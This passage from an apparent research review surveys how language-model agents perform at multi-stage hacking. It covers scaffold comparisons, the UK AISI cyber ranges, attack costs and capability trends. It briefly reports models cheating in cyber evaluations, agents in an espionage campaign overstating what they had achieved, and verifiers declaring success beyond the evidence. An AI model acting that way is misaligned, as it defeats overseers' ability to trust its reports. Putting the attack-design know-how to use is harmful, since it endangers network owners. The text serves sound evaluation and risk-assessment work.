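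Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering were not. When asked to add up as many numbers as possible in a single answer, the reasoning model GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. The independence assumption therefore failed for one generation of models, but training had largely fixed the problem in the next, at least on this simple task.

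A good fit to a constant-rate curve does not prove that steps fail independently. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks. The constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but accuracy per step in the long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

Zhao found that a model can make more errors in the early steps of a task when the whole task is longer. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, the same 24 calculation steps either as a complete task or as the first half of a 48-step task. The model got all of these 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. A second model showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the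 error rate returned to the level of a short task. This favours a planner that hands out short subtasks, provided that each one starts from a verified result.

Errors also cluster. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Clustering makes a clean run more common than the average error rate suggests, because the errors are concentrated in runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose 10% of the office agent's steps are wrong over the long run, but an error is 12 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one. The chance of an error after a right step is then 4.76%, and the chance of 20 right steps from a clean start is 0.9524²⁰, or 38%, compared with 12% if errors were independent.

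Such runs often contain information that could have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Retries help less when attempts at the same step are not independent, and often they aren't. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's repeated runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Suppose half of the office agent's failures recur on every attempt, so that it fails 5% of steps however often it tries. With three attempts per step and a perfect verifier, it then completes the claim 36% of the time, instead of 98% if the attempts were independent.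 Reflection between attempts is meant to prevent these repeated failures.

### Predictions that evidence can check

These arguments lead to different expectations about what researchers should find:

- **Feedback:** If results from outside give the loop its advantage, the same model should gain a lot from tools on tasks that clearly show whether a step worked, and little on tasks that don't.
- **Length:** If errors simply add up, success should fall steadily as researchers add stages, and a small gain in reliability should let a model complete many more. If bottlenecks matter more, failed runs should keep stopping at the same stage.
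- **Retries:** Extra attempts should stop helping early when the agent accepts its own failures or repeats the same mistake.
- **Detection:** A monitor that sees a whole run should catch attacks that look harmless one request at a time, and runs with many failed attempts should be easier to catch.
- **Labour:** People with little skill should achieve things with an agent that they could not achieve with a chatbot, and attackers should reach more targets per person. If people still have to supply a fixed share of the work, that increase should level off.

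## Controlled comparisons of agent designs and studies of where they fail

Researchers mostly compare agent designs for computer security on practice machines and puzzles with deliberate weaknesses. The first such comparisons date from 2023, when models needed much more support than they do now.

### Early designs

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tried GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on penetration tests without a scaffold. A researcher asked the model what to do, carried out its suggestion on a practice machine and told the model what happened. The models were good at single steps, such as using a tool or reading its output. But as the conversation grew, they lost track of earlier findings and kept working on whatever had come up last.

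PentestGPT divided the work among three modules to prevent this. A reasoning module planned the test and tracked its state in a tree of tasks. A generation module turned the chosen task into detailed steps, which a person still carried out, and a parsing module condensed long tool output. The researchers tested the system on 13 targets, divided into 182 subtasks. GPT-4 completed 57 subtasks with the modules and 27 without them, although the paper's introduction gives the gain as only 58.6%. The difference in whole targets was smaller. With the modules, GPT-4 solved six of the seven easy targets and two of the four medium ones, one more medium target than without them.

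Deng and colleagues then switched off one module at a time. Without the reasoning module, the system completed only 53.6% as many subtasks as the full version. Without the generation module, it did only slightly better than GPT-4 alone, even with the planner's record of the whole test. Removing the parsing module made little difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining the planner's record with detailed instructions for each step.

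In both versions a person carried out the steps and reported the results, so the experiment measured the value of dividing the work, not of feedback. It is also unclear how much the person contributed. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) notes that PentestGPT's author took some steps independently in a demonstration of the tool.

Few researchers have compared an agent directly with a person using a chatbot. Henke (2025) did so in *AutoPentest*, using GPT-4o for both on three practice machines. A team of agents worked largely on its own, while a person used the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Both completed between 15% and 25% of the subtasks, with the agents slightly ahead. The agents' runs cost $96.20 in total, compared with $20 for a month's ChatGPT subscription, but these prices leave out the person's time, which is the main thing an agent is supposed to save. The test covered only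 three machines and one model from 2024, so it doesn't settle whether agents do better than a person with a chatbot.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, claimed a larger benefit from structure. In their system, a planner explored a website and decided what to try. A manager then picked from six agents, most of them specialists in one kind of weakness, and could use findings from earlier runs to give the next agent better instructions. The researchers tested the team on copies of 14 real flaws in web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended, without telling the agents which flaw to look for.

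The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. It was 4.3 times as successful as a single GPT-4 agent on one attempt, but only 2.0 times as successful when both had five. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hierarchy and called the specialists at random, the team's success rate on one attempt fell to a thirteenth of what it had been.

An attempt by the team also involved more work than an attempt by one agent. In a run that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, the manager sent in two specialists three times each before turning to a third. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from extra tries rather than better organisation. Organisation also could not make up for a weak model. The same team exploited nothing when it ran on Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5, two open models that often repeated the same wrong approach and sometimes refused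 the task.

### Three designs on one model

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) better isolated the effect of structure. It used 30 web security puzzles from a collection by the security company XBOW. Each puzzle is a small website that hides a flag. XBOW does not publish the solutions, so models are less likely to have learned them in training. The researchers solved all 30 puzzles by hand to see where an agent went wrong.

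They built three designs with the same tools and memory:

- **Executor:** One agent explores the site, decides what to try and tries it.
- **Executor and evaluator:** An evaluator scores the executor's reason for each action before the action runs. If the score is low, it sends the executor back with advice, up to three times per action.
- **Planner, executor and evaluator:** A planner explores the site first and writes a plan, which the executor follows and the evaluator uses to judge each action.

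The evaluator in this study differs from a verifier because it judges proposals, not results.

Each design attempted every puzzle three times on GPT-5, with at most 50 steps per run. For comparison, the researchers gave the puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, but usage limits allowed only one run per puzzle. They also ran the lone executor on an older model, GPT-4.1.

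| Design and model | Puzzles solved at least once (of 30) | Puzzles solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, GPT-4.1 | 9 | not reported | not reported | 36.7 | $1.43 | 2.7 min |
| Executor, GPT-5 | 19 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 5.6 min |
| Executor and evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 13.3 min |
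| Planner, executor and evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 15.4 min |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 19 | one run only | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 4.7 min |

With GPT-5, each of the three designs solved 19 puzzles at least once, so the extra roles did not increase the number of puzzles it could solve, but they did make it more reliable. The lone executor solved five of its 19 puzzles in only one of three runs, compared with one puzzle for the full design.

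How much that reliability matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. If failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them, an attacker can run the lone executor three times and solve the same 19 puzzles. If the first failure alerts the defenders, only the first attempt counts, and the lone executor succeeded in 50% of its runs compared with 59% for the full design.

Reliability matters more when stages depend on one another. On the 19 puzzles within reach, the lone executor succeeded in 79% of its runs and the full design in 93%. At those rates, an attack with five independent stages and no retries would succeed 31% of the time with the lone executor and 70% with the full design. The rates are rough because they come from few puzzles, but they show how roles that add nothing to peak ability could still matter in a long attack.

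The full design used fewer steps because it failed less often and gave up sooner when it did fail, after about 40 steps on average. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design. The lone executor often continued to the limit of 50, moving between plausible but irrelevant ideas. In one failed run, it found a way around the site's defences by step 31, then spent most of its remaining steps searching image files. However, the full design took nearly three times as long per run as the lone executor, because the planner and evaluator worked even on easy puzzles.

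Changing the model had a much larger effect on what the agent could solve. The lone executor solved nine puzzles with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Bouchari and colleagues report no results for GPT-4.1 with a planner, so we don't know whether structure would have helped the weaker model more, as PentestGPT's results suggest.

The equal scores also understate how well Claude Code did, because it had only one attempt at each puzzle. In an average single run, the lone executor solved 15 puzzles and the full design nearly 18, while Claude Code solved 19. Claude Code ran on a different model, so its scaffold was not necessarily better. Still, the result shows that someone could match the best specialised design in the study with a product already on sale.

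The planner identified the right kind of weakness in 23 puzzles. Neither Claude Code nor any of the three designs recognised it in the other seven. The agents failed to carry out the attack in only four of the 23, so recognising the weakness was the main obstacle.

Some failures were due to the agents' setup. The agents had no web browser, which one class of puzzles requires, and the three designs could take only one action at a time, which rules out puzzles that depend on timing. Other failures were due to the model. Agents lost track in long exchanges where each step depended on the previous one. They also missed flaws that only someone who understands what the website is supposed to do would notice.

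Bouchari and colleagues concluded that the shared ceiling of 19 suggests fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. This seems too strong, since a browser might have prevented some of the failures. In a larger comparison by Peng and colleagues, ten of 13 systems solved a browser-class puzzle from the same collection. Later models have also completed whole simulated intrusions.

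### Thirteen systems on one model

Peng and colleagues found that the scaffold had a much larger effect. They tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems, all using DeepSeek-v3.2, on 22 of XBOW's puzzles. Each system attempted every puzzle twice and earned more points for harder ones, up to 130 in total. The best system scored 88 and the worst 18. Because the model was the same, the 70-point gap must come mostly from the scaffolds.

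Peng and colleagues ran two coding agents with only simple instructions, and they scored 72 and 69. Only four of the 13 purpose-built systems beat them, the best by 16 points. Most of the large effect of scaffolds therefore came from bad ones that made the model perform worse. This fits the results of Bouchari and colleagues, whose three designs were all competently built and differed little in what they could solve.

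A version of PentestGPT that other developers had modified to run without a human operator scored lowest, solving only easy puzzles. This gives some support to the suspicion that the operator contributed to the original's results, but it does not show how much, because the targets and the model had also changed since 2023.

By reading the logs, Peng and colleagues found several ways in which extra structure had failed:

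- One system had three planners, whose advice sometimes conflicted.
- In another, the executor reported so little about each failure that the planner set almost the same task again.
- A third let the agent write notes, and it often did, but it read them back in only two runs.
- A fourth shortened its history by keeping only the last ten messages, so it forgot early findings and repeated work.

CTFSOLVER, the highest-scoring system, avoided most of this by giving its agents little need to communicate. One agent explored the site and suggested several leads, and separate executors followed them in parallel until one found the flag. The three systems that in practice used a single agent all finished in the top six.

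Peng and colleagues also tested two of the systems, CTFSOLVER and the single-agent XBow-Competition, with other models. CTFSOLVER led by 88 to 77 with DeepSeek-v3.2. Both systems did better with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, and the gap narrowed to 106 against 99. XBow-Competition led by 94 to 84 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with GPT-5.2 it trailed by 55 to 74, a wider gap than with DeepSeek-v3.2.

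GPT-5.2 ranks high on general tests, and its poor result was partly due to XBow-Competition's stopping rule. XBow-Competition treated any turn without a tool call as the end of the task, and GPT-5.2 sometimes produced such a turn after about 20 of a possible 100 rounds. Because a stopping rule that works with one model can cut another off, we can't attribute fixed shares of an agent's performance to the model and the scaffold.

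In 2024, Zhu and colleagues found that removing the documents they had given to each specialist agent cut the success rate on a single attempt by more than half. But when Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six systems in 2026, four scored higher. The largest gain was from 42 to 57, in a system whose stored examples did not fit the targets and had kept the agent from looking elsewhere. Newer models' training may already cover much of what such documents contain, in which case poorly matched documents would mainly mislead the models.

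One puzzle required agents to combine several weaknesses, which makes it the closest in the set to a multi-stage attack. Only 17% of runs completed the whole chain. SickHackShark, one of the systems that succeeded, kept a list of the weaknesses it had found and gave it to the model at every step.

Another puzzle contained a publicly known flaw. In 57% of runs, the agent identified the flaw but could not exploit it. This is the opposite of what Bouchari and colleagues found, so the stage at which agents fail depends on the target.

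### Where longer runs get stuck

On behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied lateral movement in a simulated company network in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*. This covers what happens after an intruder gets in, which a puzzle with one website leaves out. In the workstation scenario, the agent starts with an ordinary user's rights on one computer and has to reach a protected resource. In the server scenario, it starts with an administrator's rights on a server and has to retrieve a restricted file through other machines.

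The acting model served as orchestrator and wrote the plans. An executor ran the commands and returned the results, and a verifier decided whether each step had worked. The verifier was the same model in a separate role. Lohrasbi and colleagues varied where the plan came from:

- **Expert:** A specialist who had already solved the scenario supplied the subtasks in order, with a test of success for each.
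- **Model:** The acting model received a general objective and wrote its own subtasks and tests.
- **Autonomous:** The model received only the objective and what it could observe from its starting point, and had to explore the network and form its plan as it went.

For each combination of model, scenario and source of plan, the researchers chose the run that made the most progress. Five other language models then read the full record of that run, and each named the main factor that held the agent back. The table shows the most common answer for the four models with the fullest results: Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

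| Source of the plan | Workstation scenario | Server scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Carrying out actions in three runs; tie between actions and planning in one | Planning in two; recovery from failure in one; tie between planning and recovery in one |
| Model | Planning in all four | Carrying out actions in three; tie between actions and planning in one |
| Autonomous | Planning in two; recovery in one; tie between planning and the surrounding framework in one | Planning in all three runs with a full set of judges |

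The judges attributed a failure to planning when the plan was incomplete, in the wrong order or based on an unchecked assumption. They attributed it to execution when the plan was sound but the agent used the wrong command, tool or machine, and to recovery when the agent had useful evidence of a failure but did not change its approach.

In the workstation scenario, as expected, agents given an expert's plan mostly got the details of each action wrong, while agents that had to write their own plan mostly failed at planning. An ordered list of subtasks doesn't help much, however, if the agent wrongly treats one as finished, which is what happened in the server scenario. Even with the expert's plan, agents went ahead without checking that they had the logins and permissions that the next step required, and none reached the last three of the ten subtasks.

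Unsupported assumptions came up repeatedly. In the workstation scenario where the model wrote the plans, they appeared in 25 of 30 judgments. In one recurring case, an agent assumed that the login details for one account would also work for another. When they didn't, it switched tools and tried the same details again.

Such a change of tool did not count as meaningful adaptation, which required the agent to test or abandon the idea behind the failed step, or to adopt a substantially different approach. In the workstation scenario, the share of judgments of no meaningful adaptation rose from 5 of 20 with the expert's plan to 15 of 20 with the model's plan and 20 of 20 in autonomous runs. In the server scenario, the share was high throughout, at 20 of 20 with each plan and 12 of 15 in autonomous runs.

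In one clear exception, Claude Opus 4.5, working from its own plan in the workstation scenario, abandoned a failing method, switched to another and completed the objective. Current models can therefore recover from a failing method, but they rarely did so, even in their best runs. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, similarly found that when they changed the addresses in a simulated network, agents that used language models coped better than other kinds of attack software but sometimes got stuck in loops of repeated or invalid actions.

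The diagnoses by Lohrasbi and colleagues are useful for describing how runs fail, but not for estimating how often. The researchers selected the best runs, so typical ones were probably worse. They had no human diagnoses to compare with the judges' answers, and at least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of the 23 sets of judgments behind the table. Each entry covers at most four runs, too few to show that the source of the plan caused the difference.

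The network had no active defenders either, so an agent could repeat a failed step without raising an alarm. Even these partial successes may overstate how well agents would do on a monitored network.

### Overconfidence when declaring success

Lohrasbi and colleagues also examined the verifier's explanations from 19 runs with successful attempts and 18 with unsuccessful ones, all in the workstation scenario with the expert's plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each explanation with the raw evidence and scored it from 0 to 1.

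| Quality of the explanation | Verdict of success | Verdict of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Based on the evidence | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Specific | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cautious | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The largest difference was that the verifier's success verdicts were more likely to go beyond the evidence than its failure verdicts, which mostly stayed within it. For example, verifiers accepted the existence of a file, or the start of a program, as proof that the program had worked as intended.

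These scores measure how well the verifier justified its verdicts, not how many verdicts were wrong, and they come from one model judging others without human labels. Overconfidence about success is more worrying than overconfidence about failure because a false pass does more harm. The judges of the full runs found that the verifier or another part of the framework had contributed to the problems in 72% to 100% of their judgments, depending on the setting.

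The false flags that Peng and colleagues found are further evidence of this, and the agents in a real espionage campaign in September 2025 also overstated what they had achieved.

An evaluator seems to work better when it has something definite to check against. Bouchari and colleagues first built one that saw each proposed action in isolation and could not tell whether the run as a whole made sense. It rejected 5% of actions on easy puzzles and 18% on hard ones, and in failed runs it and the executor tended to get stuck in loops. Once it had a plan to compare actions with, its rejection rate stayed between 11% and 15% at all difficulty levels, and the agents abandoned hopeless runs sooner.

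### What feedback on correctness adds

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much it would help if an agent could always find out whether it was right, without trusting its own verifier. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks from five benchmarks, none of them about security. All the models used the same simple ReAct scaffold and could submit an answer up to 999 times.

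In one condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other, it received a verdict on whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, a partial score. Each model had five runs per task in each condition. The table shows the average rise in success, in percentage points, from a model's first submission to its best result after resubmitting.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Significant effect of feedback on success |
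|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
| TerminalBench: tasks on a computer's command line | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |

Feedback helped greatly on Humanity's Last Exam and modestly on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, gains were also larger with feedback, but not by enough to rule out chance. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so a real effect there would have been hard to detect.

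Differences in the available tools may explain part of this pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, so their only outside information was the verdict on each answer. On the software and command-line tasks, they could already run code and see the results, and the verdict added less. HealthBench does not fit this explanation, because models had no tools there either and feedback still made no significant difference. Telling a model that its answer is wrong may help little if it cannot produce a better one.

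The agent still received the ordinary results of its actions in both conditions, so the experiment measured how much a verdict adds to a working loop. It did not measure how much the loop adds to a single prompt, which could be much more.

The scoring also makes feedback look less valuable than it would be in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, even if the model had no way of knowing which one. When they counted only the first or only the last answer in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

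Without feedback, most runs ended because the model kept repeating its answers. On four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% stopped after the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Few runs used up their budget, although larger budgets raised scores on several benchmarks, including separate tests of hacking skill.

Starting afresh is one way out of such repetition. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It rose by only three to six points on the other three benchmarks, where the results of the agent's earlier actions persist in its environment. Lateral movement is more like these tasks, because each step builds on access the agent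 already has. An attacker with a fixed budget and a single target would probably gain little by splitting the budget among many short runs.

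## Tests on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether an agent can get through a whole sequence of stages in a simulated network, whereas a hacking puzzle ends when the agent finds the flag.

### How a range scores an attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before and after release, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then used puzzles, and later built its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI built the ranges because puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing how defenders monitor a network.

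*CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a security company that tests new models, describes models that write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order, follow a branching operation or fix errors that their own actions caused. Irregular builds its scenarios from attack trees, which record the conditions for each step and the earlier steps it depends on.

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

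AISI averages the number of steps an agent completes per run, usually over ten runs. This partial score lets researchers compare models that cannot yet finish every step. With pass-or-fail scoring, every model before April 2026 would have scored zero.

Partial progress is harder to interpret than a complete run, however. Damage doesn't rise in proportion to the steps completed, and an intruder who gets through 20 of the 32 may have reached nothing worth stealing. AISI also points out that the score doesn't show why a model stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or lost track of what it was doing in a long operation.

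Models sometimes break the rules of these tests. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model got its score.

### The first complete runs

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles but finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

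The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had been equally likely to fail, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would average only about 12 steps in the others. The failed runs therefore got further than a constant failure rate would predict. The later steps may have been harder, or the runs may have used up their budget, but ten runs are too few to be sure.

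AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so its failure to finish the range is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

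| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | not completed |

The difference between three and six successes in ten runs could easily be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.5's score was 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and 3 of 10 in AISI's later post.

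Both networks were small and weakly defended, with no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. This matters a lot for an agent that succeeds by trying repeatedly. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation on the first range in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

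### A plain loop was enough

AISI used a simple agent on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, describe the agent as a standard ReAct-style loop. The model received feedback on whether it had completed the whole attack, but not on partial progress.

A model therefore no longer needs a team of planners, executors and verifiers to complete a chain of 32 steps. In earlier comparisons on puzzles, separate roles had already improved reliability more than the range of problems models could solve. An attacker with a strong enough model and the money for a long run may not need to design a pipeline to break into a weakly defended network, which makes access to the model more important than knowledge of agent design.

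AISI's scores may also be too low, because AISI used a simple scaffold and says that models could do better with a stronger one. But a more elaborate scaffold won't necessarily help an attacker, since many of the elaborate systems that Peng and colleagues tested scored below a plain coding agent.

We can't tell from these runs how much the loop adds to single-shot prompting. To measure that, AISI would need a second set of runs in which people carried out a chatbot's suggestions by hand. Its estimate of 20 expert hours suggests that the agent saves a lot of skilled labour, but doesn't show how much of that labour a chatbot would have saved.

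### More tokens, more steps

AISI let each run on The Last Ones use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes text. Most of those tokens can come from the transcript, which the model rereads at every call. If the transcript averages 100,000 tokens, the limit allows about 1,000 calls.

The average number of completed steps kept rising up to this limit, and AISI expected it to rise further with a larger budget. An agent that failed a run might therefore have got further on the same network if the evaluators had let it continue.

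McFadyen and colleagues plotted success against tokens used for 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Two of the sets, The Last Ones and a collection of 71 puzzles, tested hacking, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Using more tokens improved results on both, and newer models usually gained more because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. With few tokens, an old and a new model can look similar, even though the new one would do far better if both were allowed to continue.

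These curves help show who could carry out an attack. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, while results at low budgets indicate what people with few resources could do. A score at one budget isn't enough to judge both. However, the curves leave out the risk of detection, which grows with each extra action.

### Zero Energy

AISI had known since spring that it needed a harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

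AISI placed weaknesses in the earlier ranges to form a route for the attacker, but Zero Energy had no such route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model can find and exploit its own path through a network that experts designed to be secure.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had done so without human help in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

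| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A computing infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A perfect record over 12 runs leaves some uncertainty, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, is still far too large to be chance, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

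How the Astra models got in matters as much as their score. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Bouchari and colleagues had found that agents often failed because they did not recognise what kind of weakness they were facing, but the Astra models could investigate an unfamiliar network until they found a weakness.

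AISI said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this level if, without human involvement, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy most directly tests the second criterion.

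Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

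Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This could make an attack harder, because an intruder has fewer ways in, or easier, because there is less to search through.

An active security team might have had time to stop the median attack, which took 15 hours, if it noticed early. But an attack as fast as the quickest run could start in the evening and finish before the office opened. The test can't show how often a team would notice, because it gave the models no reason to avoid detection.

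Every completed run succeeded, so each success with GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $168. This low cost matters because an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 such runs. The estimate leaves out the cost of choosing victims, hiding the operation and using what it yields. It also assumes a model without safeguards, which OpenAI does not offer to the general public. According to Thesis9, the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on high-risk cyber work and checks on people who want fewer restrictions.

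### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI on a different set of multi-stage attacks. It also tested single skills, so the two kinds of result can be compared. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these average success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
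| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

Success in whole scenarios more than doubled, while most single tasks left little room for improvement. Small gains in reliability that compound over a chain of steps could explain this. In a chain of 20 equally reliable steps, for example, raising each step's success rate from 93.7% to 97.4% raises overall success from 27% to 59%. Real scenarios are less uniform, and better planning or recovery could produce the same result, so the calculation shows only that large leaps in skill aren't necessary.

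Evasion, or avoiding detection, was the one skill on which scores did not improve. It is also the skill that matters least on a range with no active defenders, so a model could make great progress on ranges while remaining about as easy to catch as its predecessor.

Irregular also tested the models on 226 tasks involving current, real software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Below that level, Irregular's advance difficulty ratings were unreliable, since both models did better on tasks rated hard than on those rated medium.

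Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This and AISI's result can both be true, because "hardened" has no fixed threshold. Zero Energy used many standard defensive practices, but the agent began with a head start. Some of Irregular's targets were probably much better protected, so a model could defeat Zero Energy and still fail against them.

### Cyber time horizons

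AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured, as METR does, by the time a human expert would need. It uses narrow tasks that test particular skills, because two ranges were too few to reveal a trend. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Expert time is an inexact measure of difficulty, since some tasks that people do quickly are hard for a model.

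In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview arrived seven months after Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on every attempt at all six AISI tasks estimated to take over eight hours. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the speed of progress, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

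Other estimates of the earlier trend are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* estimated about five months for hacking, using METR's method on five other collections of tasks. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for multi-stage attacks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few timings of people doing them, and the longest was 12 hours. Once a model solves nearly all of these tasks, AISI cannot tell whether its horizon is 15 hours or 100. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps scores low enough to compare. Without it, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. But each run on The Last Ones could use 40 times as many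 tokens.

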